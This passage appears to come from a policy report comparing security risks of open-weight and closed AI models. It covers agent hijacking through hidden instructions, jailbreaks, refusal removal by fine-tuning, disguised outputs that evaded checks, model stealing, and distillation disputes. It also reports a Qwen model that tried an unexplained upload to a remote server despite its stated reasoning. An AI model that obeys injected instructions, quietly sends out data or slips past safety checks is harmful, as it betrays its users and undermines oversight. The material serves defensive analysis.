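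Booz Allen's evidence is weak in places. The models refused so many requests that the company could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs, spread across five models, eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions. An increase of 5% could easily be due to chance. Booz Allen is also a major US government contractor, so it has an interest in the subject.

The other study tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those it wrote for a Chinese one. Asking for secure code did not remove the difference. The absolute figures were 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one (三村, 2026, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*).

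Given those figures, the difference between customers seems less important than the baseline, since even the favoured customer got a hackable application more often than not. A company that reviews all the code a model writes before using it, as it should with any model, will be much safer than one that only avoids certain words in its prompts.

Luria's company, Hirundo, changed the model's weights to remove its political alignment and says this closed the gap. On ten other tasks, the changed version produced working applications as often as the original. Hirundo sells this kind of service, so an independent test would be useful. If the repair works, it illustrates a benefit of open weights, because an outside company could not have made this change to a closed model.

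Closed models might also have unintended triggers. One good result for Claude is not enough to rule them out, and outsiders have fewer ways to look for the cause.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. Booz Allen adds that running each test once is not enough, because the same prompt can produce good code one time and poor code the next. A company could run the same prompts many times with and without its name, industry and country, and compare the resulting code. If the task doesn't require those details, it may be wise to leave them out.

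### What happened when a Qwen model tried to upload a file?

An incident from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to explain strange behaviour in a partly open model. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning ruled out using any tools. The model then looked through a temporary folder, checked the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere was running the model in an isolated environment, which blocked the upload.

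Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely. The Israeli security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times, as described in its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, notes that the destination varied in these replays. This fits a confused model better than a planned theft, since a thief would want the data to go to one particular place, but it does not settle the question.

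The behaviour also occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, so an adopter would be unlikely to find it by testing. The formula for the chance of at least one leak applies here too, with calls in place of recipients. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 calls has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and an adopter would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. But KIberblick reports that people have downloaded this model more than three million times, so it may handle that many calls very quickly.

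Isolating the model is the best protection because it works whatever the cause. Cohere's isolated environment would have stopped deliberate spying and model error equally well. An adopter can isolate a model by running it on a machine that can connect only to the few addresses it needs.

Closed products raise similar suspicions. In July 2026 a Chinese government platform warned that some versions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code could send users' location and identity to remote servers without consent. Anthropic replied that the code was meant to detect prohibited access and attempts to copy its models, according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide*. No public independent audit had shown that the code allowed remote control or the theft of source code.

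### How easily do hostile instructions take over a model?

Many companies use models as agents, which read emails, run programs and carry out other tasks with little supervision. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's passwords. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and cannot always tell which parts are instructions to follow. Hijacking harms the agent's own user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get around the model's safeguards.

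CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) in September 2025. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

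The figure of 12 times is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. An adopter would face very different risks if the success rate rose from 1% to 12% than if it rose from 8% to 96%. CAISI's announcement also had a political purpose, with the Secretary of Commerce presenting the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. This is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but not to dismiss the measurements.

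One of the four American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so the results do not show that open weights make a model easy to hijack. DeepSeek probably put less effort into training its models to resist attacks, and another developer of open-weight models could put in more.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test of whether attacks could hijack models working with simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks, with four malicious goals, and chose the most effective attack for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

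This second test was small, with only one malicious goal and five runs. CAISI also tested the closed models with their providers' safeguards, which gave them an advantage. It added no safeguards to the open-weight models because a company that downloads one gets none automatically. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what an adopter gets by simply installing the model, but it probably understates how well GLM-5.2 would do with a good filter. Part of the remaining gap comes from missing safeguards, which an adopter can add, rather than from the weights.

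GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. This is a large improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 results, though the percentages are not directly comparable because CAISI has since changed its tests.

Adopters of other recent models have less information about how well those models resist attack. CAISI's (2026) full evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost but not hijacking. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI concentrated on how well the model could hack, and a model can be very good at hacking but poor at resisting attack.

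No current model, open or closed, is safe from hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. More capable models were not consistently safer.

The contest also showed that attacks on well-defended models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less likely. A company that adopts a poorly defended model may therefore be exposed to attacks that people developed for other models.

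Hijacking is also possible outside the laboratory. Check Point Research describes how researchers hid instructions in the files of open-source projects and got Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two tools built on closed models, to run the researchers' programs. The attack worked when the tools had permission to act automatically. Check Point also reports that Google researchers scanned the public web and found a growing number of hidden instructions meant for AI agents, though most were still unsophisticated.

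Publishing a model's weights lets attackers practise on their own copy as often as they like without anyone noticing, whereas practising on a hosted model risks alerting the provider. An attack that works on their copy will probably also work on the adopter's, unless the adopter has changed the model or added defences.

Adopters cannot count on the model to recognise an attack, so they should limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent that reads messages from strangers should not also have access to passwords or be able to send money without a person's approval. A filter on incoming text can also catch some attacks. These measures are useful with any model, but a company that runs its own has to set them up itself.

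### How can harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

An adopter can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on thousands of customer questions, each paired with a helpful answer. The examples are all harmless, but none contains a refusal. Fine-tuning changes some of the weights that the model uses to refuse requests, and every example trains it to do what the user asks. The bank may end up with a model that is better at answering questions about mortgages but also more likely to help with fraud.

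In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning two models on popular collections of harmless instructions made them answer more harmful requests. With one collection, the share that Meta's Llama 2 answered rose from under 1% to about 16%, and the share that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered rose from about 5% to more than 30%. These models are old, and the effect on a current one could be larger or smaller. But Tse and colleagues warned in 2026 that existing safety measures do not adequately address the problem.

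Closed models share this weakness if their providers let customers fine-tune them, as the GPT-3.5 result shows. But a provider is more likely to notice the problem, because it can test each customised model before it goes into use, and its filters still apply afterwards. An adopter who fine-tunes a downloaded model may have no filter and no reason to suspect a problem, because the model will seem to work well at its new task.

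The basic remedy is to run the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. This takes little effort and also catches any loss of safety caused by a later round of training. Adopters can reduce the damage by including some refusals in their own training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in 2023 that a few hundred examples of safe answers, about 3% of the data, made fine-tuned Llama models considerably safer. With too many of these examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions. Some of the tamper-resistant methods that Hossain and colleagues tested may also be enough to prevent this kind of accidental damage.

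### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run programs on the computer that opens them. These files usually use pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains data and instructions for reassembling it, and the computer follows these instructions when it loads the file. If an attacker has added other instructions, the computer may follow those too, before anyone has used the model.

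The safetensors format is safer than the older pickle format because it stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description and has no place for instructions. Many developers have switched to it, but Kellas and colleagues reported in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

A file can use pickle without being malicious. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned about 1.4 million collections of model files on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, or nearly 4%. That total includes files that use risky functions for innocent reasons, and the scan did not establish how many could do harm. Scanners also miss some malicious files. A simpler safeguard is to accept only safetensors files and open anything else on an isolated machine.

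The risk of loading a model in pickle format comes from distributing files to the public, so it does not affect customers of a hosted model. Releasing the training data would not remove the risk, because a fully open model in pickle format is just as risky to load.

### Serving software and exposed servers

An adopter also needs software to serve the model, and often other programs to connect it to databases and websites. Programmers have written much of this software quickly, and it has the same kinds of flaws as other new software. Some programs accept data from the network without checking who sent it, then load it unsafely with pickle. In November 2025 the company Oligo Security reported that one such flaw had spread to several serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, because developers had copied code from one another. Check Point reports the same kind of flaw in software for controlling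 robots, where it could have physical consequences.

Other flaws let one customer see another's information. Check Point Research reports that four flaws in Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, could give strangers access to conversations and uploaded files. Two of the flaws are critical, and Dify has released a version that fixes all four.

Attackers also tamper with the software before adopters install it. In one case, they inserted malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many different models. The code searched for passwords and cloud credentials. The site that distributed those versions has since removed them. Companies that used LiteLLM only to reach closed models were also at risk.

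The simplest mistake is to leave a server open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in an office, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on. If an owner changes that setting without adding a password, anyone who finds the address can use the model. In January 2026, researchers at SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such servers in 130 countries. Nearly half listed tool use among their models' capabilities, so a stranger might be able to do more than chat.

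The researchers collected these addresses over 293 days, and the number online at any one time was much lower. Home internet addresses also change, so the total may count some machines more than once. Even so, many people clearly run a model without securing it.

Check Point Research reports that attackers used a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into a company's system through an exposed server. They copied information from its main database, deleted the database and demanded money. The attack did not depend on the model, so it would have worked whether the model's weights were secret or public.

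Closed services have software flaws too. The same researchers list a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a hosted service for building chatbots, that let a user with limited permissions insert lasting malicious code. Google could fix that flaw for all its customers, whereas the owners of a Langflow server must learn about a flaw themselves, install the update and check whether anyone has already broken in.

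Adopters can avoid most of these problems with ordinary security work, such as keeping model servers off the public internet, requiring a password, giving the serving software as little access as possible and installing updates promptly. A company with a good security team may do this better than some hosting providers, but a school or small charity without one would probably be safer with a hosted model.

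### Why do fixes fail to reach downloaded copies?

A fix for serving software helps only the adopters who install it. As with the Firefox fixes, publishing one also shows attackers where to look for the flaw on machines that still run the old version.

Faults in a model's weights are harder to fix than faults in software code. A software update may change only a few lines, but to correct a model, the developer usually trains it further and publishes a complete new set of weights. The new model may also behave differently in ways unrelated to the fault, so a careful adopter will want to retest it fully. An adopter that fine-tuned the old version must repeat that work on the new one. Many adopters will reasonably question whether the fix is worth the extra work.

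Derivative models make the problem worse. When a developer fixes a flaw in the original, the models that other people have made from it still have the flaw. Their makers may no longer maintain them, and the companies that use them may not know which original they came from. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one widely used model can therefore cause failures in many products at once. Dependence on original models is also quite concentrated. Luria cites research showing that 70% of newly fine-tuned models now start from a Chinese one.

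Anyone can download Hirundo's version of Qwen3-Coder, but people who already have the original will still get the old behaviour unless they replace it.

An adopter can prepare by keeping a list of every model it uses, with each model's source, version, later modifications and the programs that run it. Someone should be responsible for watching for announcements about each item. The company also needs tests to run on any new version, and a way to return to the old one if the tests fail. This takes time and money, which a company should count when it compares a free download with the price of a hosted service.

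## What are the risks when the weights stay private but other parts are open?

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still show customers detailed outputs, let them fine-tune the model, connect it to open software or publish its training methods. Outsiders can use any of these to copy some of the model's abilities or get around its safeguards. No one has publicly shown that they recovered the full weights of a leading model this way, and the developer can usually change its service once it notices a problem.

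### What do detailed outputs reveal?

A language model scores every token it might produce next, then picks one. Some hosted services give customers extra data along with the chosen text, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities are useful to programmers, but they also contain some information about the model's internal workings.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used such numbers to recover part of several closed OpenAI models. They studied the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into token scores. In ada, a small GPT-3 model, this layer expands 1,024 internal values into tens of thousands of scores. Because so many scores come from so few values, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the layer's width and, with enough queries, a close equivalent of its weights.

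Recovering the layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, a larger model. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team found only the width, for $200 and $800 respectively, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed the widths.

The last layer is a small part of a model and cannot run alone. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, which Carlini and colleagues used to check their method, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), calls its own contributions modest.

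The attack is now mostly of historical interest. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team warned providers in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to combine the feature that shows token probabilities with the one that adjusts them. This made the attack much more expensive, but it also restricted customers with honest uses for both features. Anthropic had never offered the second feature, so its models were not vulnerable.

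A model's ordinary text output can also expose training data that its developer has withheld. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and got it to repeat more than 10,000 passages from its training data.

### How does distillation work?

Distillation means training a new model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them until its answers resemble the teacher's. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different architecture.

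Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. The practice becomes contentious when a company distils a competitor's closed model without permission, usually in breach of the terms of service.

Distillation can be very cheap. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then spent under $100 training a small LLaMA model on them to follow instructions. Later that year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

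A student model can learn more from step-by-step reasoning than from a final answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, to make much smaller models considerably better at mathematics and programming. Developers of closed models now try to keep this reasoning private. Claude, for example, gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training but also gives honest customers less information about how the model reached its answer.

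### What did American developers accuse Chinese ones of in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

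Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven companies. The table compares the numbers of exchanges in Anthropic's two reports.

| Company | February report | September report | Period covered in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
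| Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | None given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | None given |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company was most active. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was roughly half of Alibaba's. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student model improved.

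Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

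Attribution is harder when companies share resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a grey market in which sellers make money by selling access, and logs useful for distillation are a by-product. It expects sellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban.

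The September report also alleges that some companies passed their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some of the requests contained working passwords and internal company code. If this is true, customers sent private information to an American company without knowing it. People who ran Kimi's public weights on their own machines would have avoided this.

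On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory listed which American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale.

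### How convincing are the accusations and replies?

In the best-known dispute, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July, which left almost no time to train a new model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

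Xian's reply is a good argument that Fable was not K3's main source. It does not rule out a short final round of training on Fable's answers, or earlier distillation of older Claude models. Anthropic's September report says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Claude Opus models, which does not support Kratsios's specific claim about Fable.

Other experts objected that a model's outputs are not under copyright, so copying them is not theft of intellectual property. But a company can break a contract or use false identities without infringing copyright.

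China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim of distillation while arguing that both countries widely practise it, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In September the ministry called the accusations groundless, complained of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

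Few of these replies address the evidence about accounts. In June the same newspaper asked Alibaba about an earlier accusation but had received no response by publication. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who saw the accusation as an American attempt to hold back a competitor. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later.

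The charge that Anthropic is applying a double standard has some merit. Fortune (2026) compared the company's complaint with its own $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case. But Anthropic's past conduct is not evidence about what DeepSeek or Alibaba did.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers collected very large numbers of answers from American models, but much weaker evidence that their models mainly depend on those answers, because no one outside the companies can see the training data. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios acknowledged in his April memo that copies do not match the full abilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted the copies' abilities would last as American companies got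 better at blocking distillation.

If a developer publishes the weights of a student model made by distillation, abilities that the teacher's provider tried to control become permanently available. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student. Its developer can add others, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro differed widely in how often they refused hacking requests.

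Safeguards on a teacher model can limit what a student model learns from it. Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking questions, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company. A provider's restrictions may therefore achieve little if a competitor with a similar model is less careful.

### Why can hosted fine-tuning weaken safeguards?

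A customer who fine-tunes a closed model never sees its weights but chooses the examples that change them. Some examples can make the model stop refusing harmful requests, much as tampering with a downloaded model can.

Weakening a model's safeguards can take very little data. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues weakened GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and the altered model complied with up to 95% of harmful requests.

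The provider still has the usual controls of a hosted service, which a developer gives up by publishing weights. It can also reject suspicious training files and delete the customised model. Toh and Jain (2026) therefore argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that providers can detect and reverse an attack made through a fine-tuning service.

Providers can reverse an attack more easily than they can detect it. In 2024 Halawi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on data in which no single example looked harmful. The resulting model acted on 99% of harmful requests in a disguised form that the checks they tested did not catch. A provider that later finds such a model can delete it, but someone may already have used it.

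Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness of fine-tuning. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the ability to remove safeguards from open models doesn't justify leaving them out, since people can remove them from closed models too. Both points are reasonable, but they don't make the risks of open and closed models equal, because a closed model's provider can withdraw a customised version or stop offering fine-tuning altogether.

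### OpenClaw and open agent software

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released under another name in November 2025. It became very popular early in 2026. Users install it on a computer and connect it to their email, files and messaging apps, and to a model, often a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

When a user asks OpenClaw to find an invoice, the program sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns an instruction to search a folder, OpenClaw runs the search and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The model's instructions therefore take effect on the user's computer even though its weights stay on the provider's computers.

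The user controls permissions through OpenClaw's settings and the computer's. The maintainers choose the default settings, which many people never change. The model's provider can refuse a request or close an account, but cannot stop a user from giving the agent access to a folder full of passwords. Because the code is open, a user can also remove any approval step.

Researchers soon found serious faults in OpenClaw. One could let an attacker take control of OpenClaw, and run commands on the user's computer through it, if the user opened a malicious link. The maintainers fixed this at the end of January 2026. Soon afterwards, the company Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 were malicious. A better model would not have fixed the link fault and could have helped only somewhat with the malicious add-ons.

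The risk of hijacking depends on both the model and the software. Anthropic lists hidden instructions aimed at OpenClaw as one of the methods opportunistic criminals use. A model that resists such instructions reduces the danger, and so does software that requires the user's approval before sending a file to a stranger.

Each party is therefore responsible for roughly what it can change. The maintainers are responsible for flaws in the code, unsafe defaults and checks on add-ons in their marketplace. The provider is responsible for how well its model resists hijacking and for acting on misuse it can see. The user decides what the agent can access and when to install updates. A court might divide liability differently, and volunteers who maintain free software may have little money to pay damages.

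Agents also send a provider much more private material than a typical chat does, so the provider's honesty matters more. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions, many of them from OpenClaw, and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. The sessions included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users. Inspecting OpenClaw's code would not have revealed this, because it happened on Xiaomi's side.

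### Do published recipes help people rebuild a withheld ability?

A training recipe describes the data, settings and order of steps that produced a model. It saves other developers from repeating failed experiments, but they still need data and computing power.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is an early example. In February 2019, the company described its method but withheld the largest version because of concerns about misuse. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published its own weights in November. Withholding them had kept outsiders from having a similar model for only about six months.

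Today's leading models cost too much for a small group to train, so a recipe for the whole process would be of little use to one. Recipes for the later stages of training are easier to use, because anyone can start from an open-weight model. After DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 to reason, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced part of the effect within days for under $30. Their small model learned only to solve a number puzzle, so this was far from rebuilding R1.

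The same reasoning applies to more dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from later training, so a detailed recipe for that training would probably help an attacker more than a description of the model's architecture.

Research code can also make an existing model more useful for attacks. Public programs such as PentAGI direct AI agents through the stages of a cyberattack. Anthropic reports that these programs reproduce much of the system behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign it described in 2025. Security teams use such programs to test their own networks, so withholding the code would hurt defenders too.

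Publishing a security flaw is easier to justify than publishing a recipe for a dangerous ability. Carlini and colleagues gave providers time to act before describing their attack, and another team had independently found the same flaw, so secrecy would not have protected the providers for long. Advance notice helps less with a recipe, because no single company can fix the problem.

There is good evidence that weaknesses researchers found in open models have carried over to closed ones, but little on how often this happens with current models. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues developed jailbreaks on open-weight models that also worked on closed ones, though far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. The American government's hijacking contest showed a similar pattern. A provider that learns of a fault in an open model should test its own models for it, but customers should not assume that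 every model has it.

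## Who is responsible when a modified model causes harm?

In the European Union, the company that sells a finished product is the most likely to owe compensation when a modified model injures someone. The liability of the person who modified the model, and of the developer who published the original, is much less certain. American state laws on advanced models aim to prevent catastrophes and leave compensation to ordinary courts. Chinese courts ask whether the provider of the AI was at fault.

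### From published weights to an injured user

Suppose an American company trains a model with 70 billion weights and publishes them under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company's acceptable use policy, on a separate web page, forbids using the model to give medical advice that no professional has reviewed. A hobbyist who posts under a pseudonym fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing requests, then uploads the result to a public hosting site under the Apache label, without mentioning the policy.

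A small Belgian company finds that this copy answers health questions more readily than the original, and builds a paid health app on it. A customer asks the app how much of a painkiller she can take. The original model would have told her to ask a pharmacist, but the app answers with a dangerous dose. She takes it and suffers liver damage.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it promised |
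|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, and that people often remove refusals | The training, the tests before release and the licence | A model card describing careful answers on health; no warranty |
| Hobbyist | What the fine-tuning changed | The modified weights and their description | Nothing |
| Hosting site | Little beyond the labels and description | Whether to keep, label or delete the copy | To act on reports of content that breaks its rules |
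| App company | Who would use the app and for what | The choice of model, the filters, the tests and the warnings | A helpful health assistant |

The developer did not know that anyone would sell this copy to patients, the app company did not know exactly what the hobbyist had changed, and the customer did not know that her app contained a modified model.

### Do models come with rules for their use?

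Developers can try to govern later use through a model card, an acceptable use policy and a licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 99.6% had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2%.

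The figure for safety is generous, because Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords. A card that warns that the model "may generate harmful content" can count even if the developer never explains what it tested or how the safeguards failed. The figure for use policies would rise to about 40% if it included Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the team left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. That seems right, because a policy that downloaders never see is unlikely to influence them.

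Popular models were no better documented than the rest. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often a model card used terms related to governance. The developer's habits mattered much more. Meta and Google generally included more safety terms than Alibaba did.

Model cards also tend to leave out a model's ancestry, such as which other models supplied its training data or shaped its refusals. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage". The Belgian company would have needed that information to learn that its model had once refused to answer the question that led to its customer's injury.

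### Why do permissive licences undercut use policies?

A person who passes on material under Apache 2.0 must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any changed files. These are the only conditions, so the hobbyist could meet them all without obeying the developer's policy.

A developer who argues that the policy is a separate contract would normally need to show that the user agreed to it. Clicking "I accept" before a download is fairly good evidence of agreement. A link at the bottom of a page is much weaker evidence, and Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user had no clear notice of. The Belgian company downloaded its copy from the hobbyist's page, so it never agreed to anything with the developer.

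It is also unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and no court has settled the question. Copyright usually requires a human author, but a computer sets the weights during training. Open-source licences permit copying that would otherwise be illegal, so if nobody owns copyright in the weights, breaking the licence may not infringe anything.

Some developers write the restrictions into the licence itself, as Meta did for Llama. In the Hugging Face sample, 17.8% of models had a custom licence of this kind and 61.4% had a permissive one. A custom licence strengthens the developer's legal claim but doesn't help it find out who is breaking the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

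Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached and a model card in place of the usual copyright notice. This would remove the contradiction between the two documents, but the licence would lose the open-source label, because the Open Source Initiative does not accept licences that restrict how people use the software. The proposal would mainly help honest companies that want to know the rules, and would do very little to stop people who intend to break them.

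### What happens to licence terms in modified copies?

Licence terms often disappear as people copy and adapt a model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. It defines "permissive washing" as labelling something as free to use while omitting the documents that make the permission valid.

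Among models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications built on models that had both, only 5.75% kept the notice. Ordinary software developers did much better with their own licences. Of the applications, which came from the code-sharing site GitHub, 74.2% had proper licence documents of their own.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who rely on such a label may lack valid permission, which could expose them to lawsuits. That risk is smaller if copyright turns out not to protect weights. The audit shows how rarely people pass on even short, standard documents, though it measured lost licence texts and credits rather than lost restrictions on use.

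In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to become more permissive from a model to its derivatives, often in breach of the original terms. Model cards also became shorter. Jewitt and colleagues had earlier found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive licence clauses. A company that reads only a derivative model's licence could therefore easily be wrong about what it is allowed to do with the model.

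### What does the EU exempt open-source models from?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the finished systems that companies build from them. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have four basic duties. They must document the model for regulators, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

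Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, though they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. It does not have to publish the training code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

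The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow the exemption. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to seek separate permission, as Llama's did. The guidelines allow some proportionate safety restrictions, but it is unclear how much this helps a developer whose use policy is long or who can change it at any time.

The Belgian company in the example needs to know how the model behaves on medical questions and how easily its refusals can be removed. Under the exemption, the developer of this open model would not have to supply information about its limits, as the provider of a closed model would. An adopter can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but a small company may lack the skill to do so.

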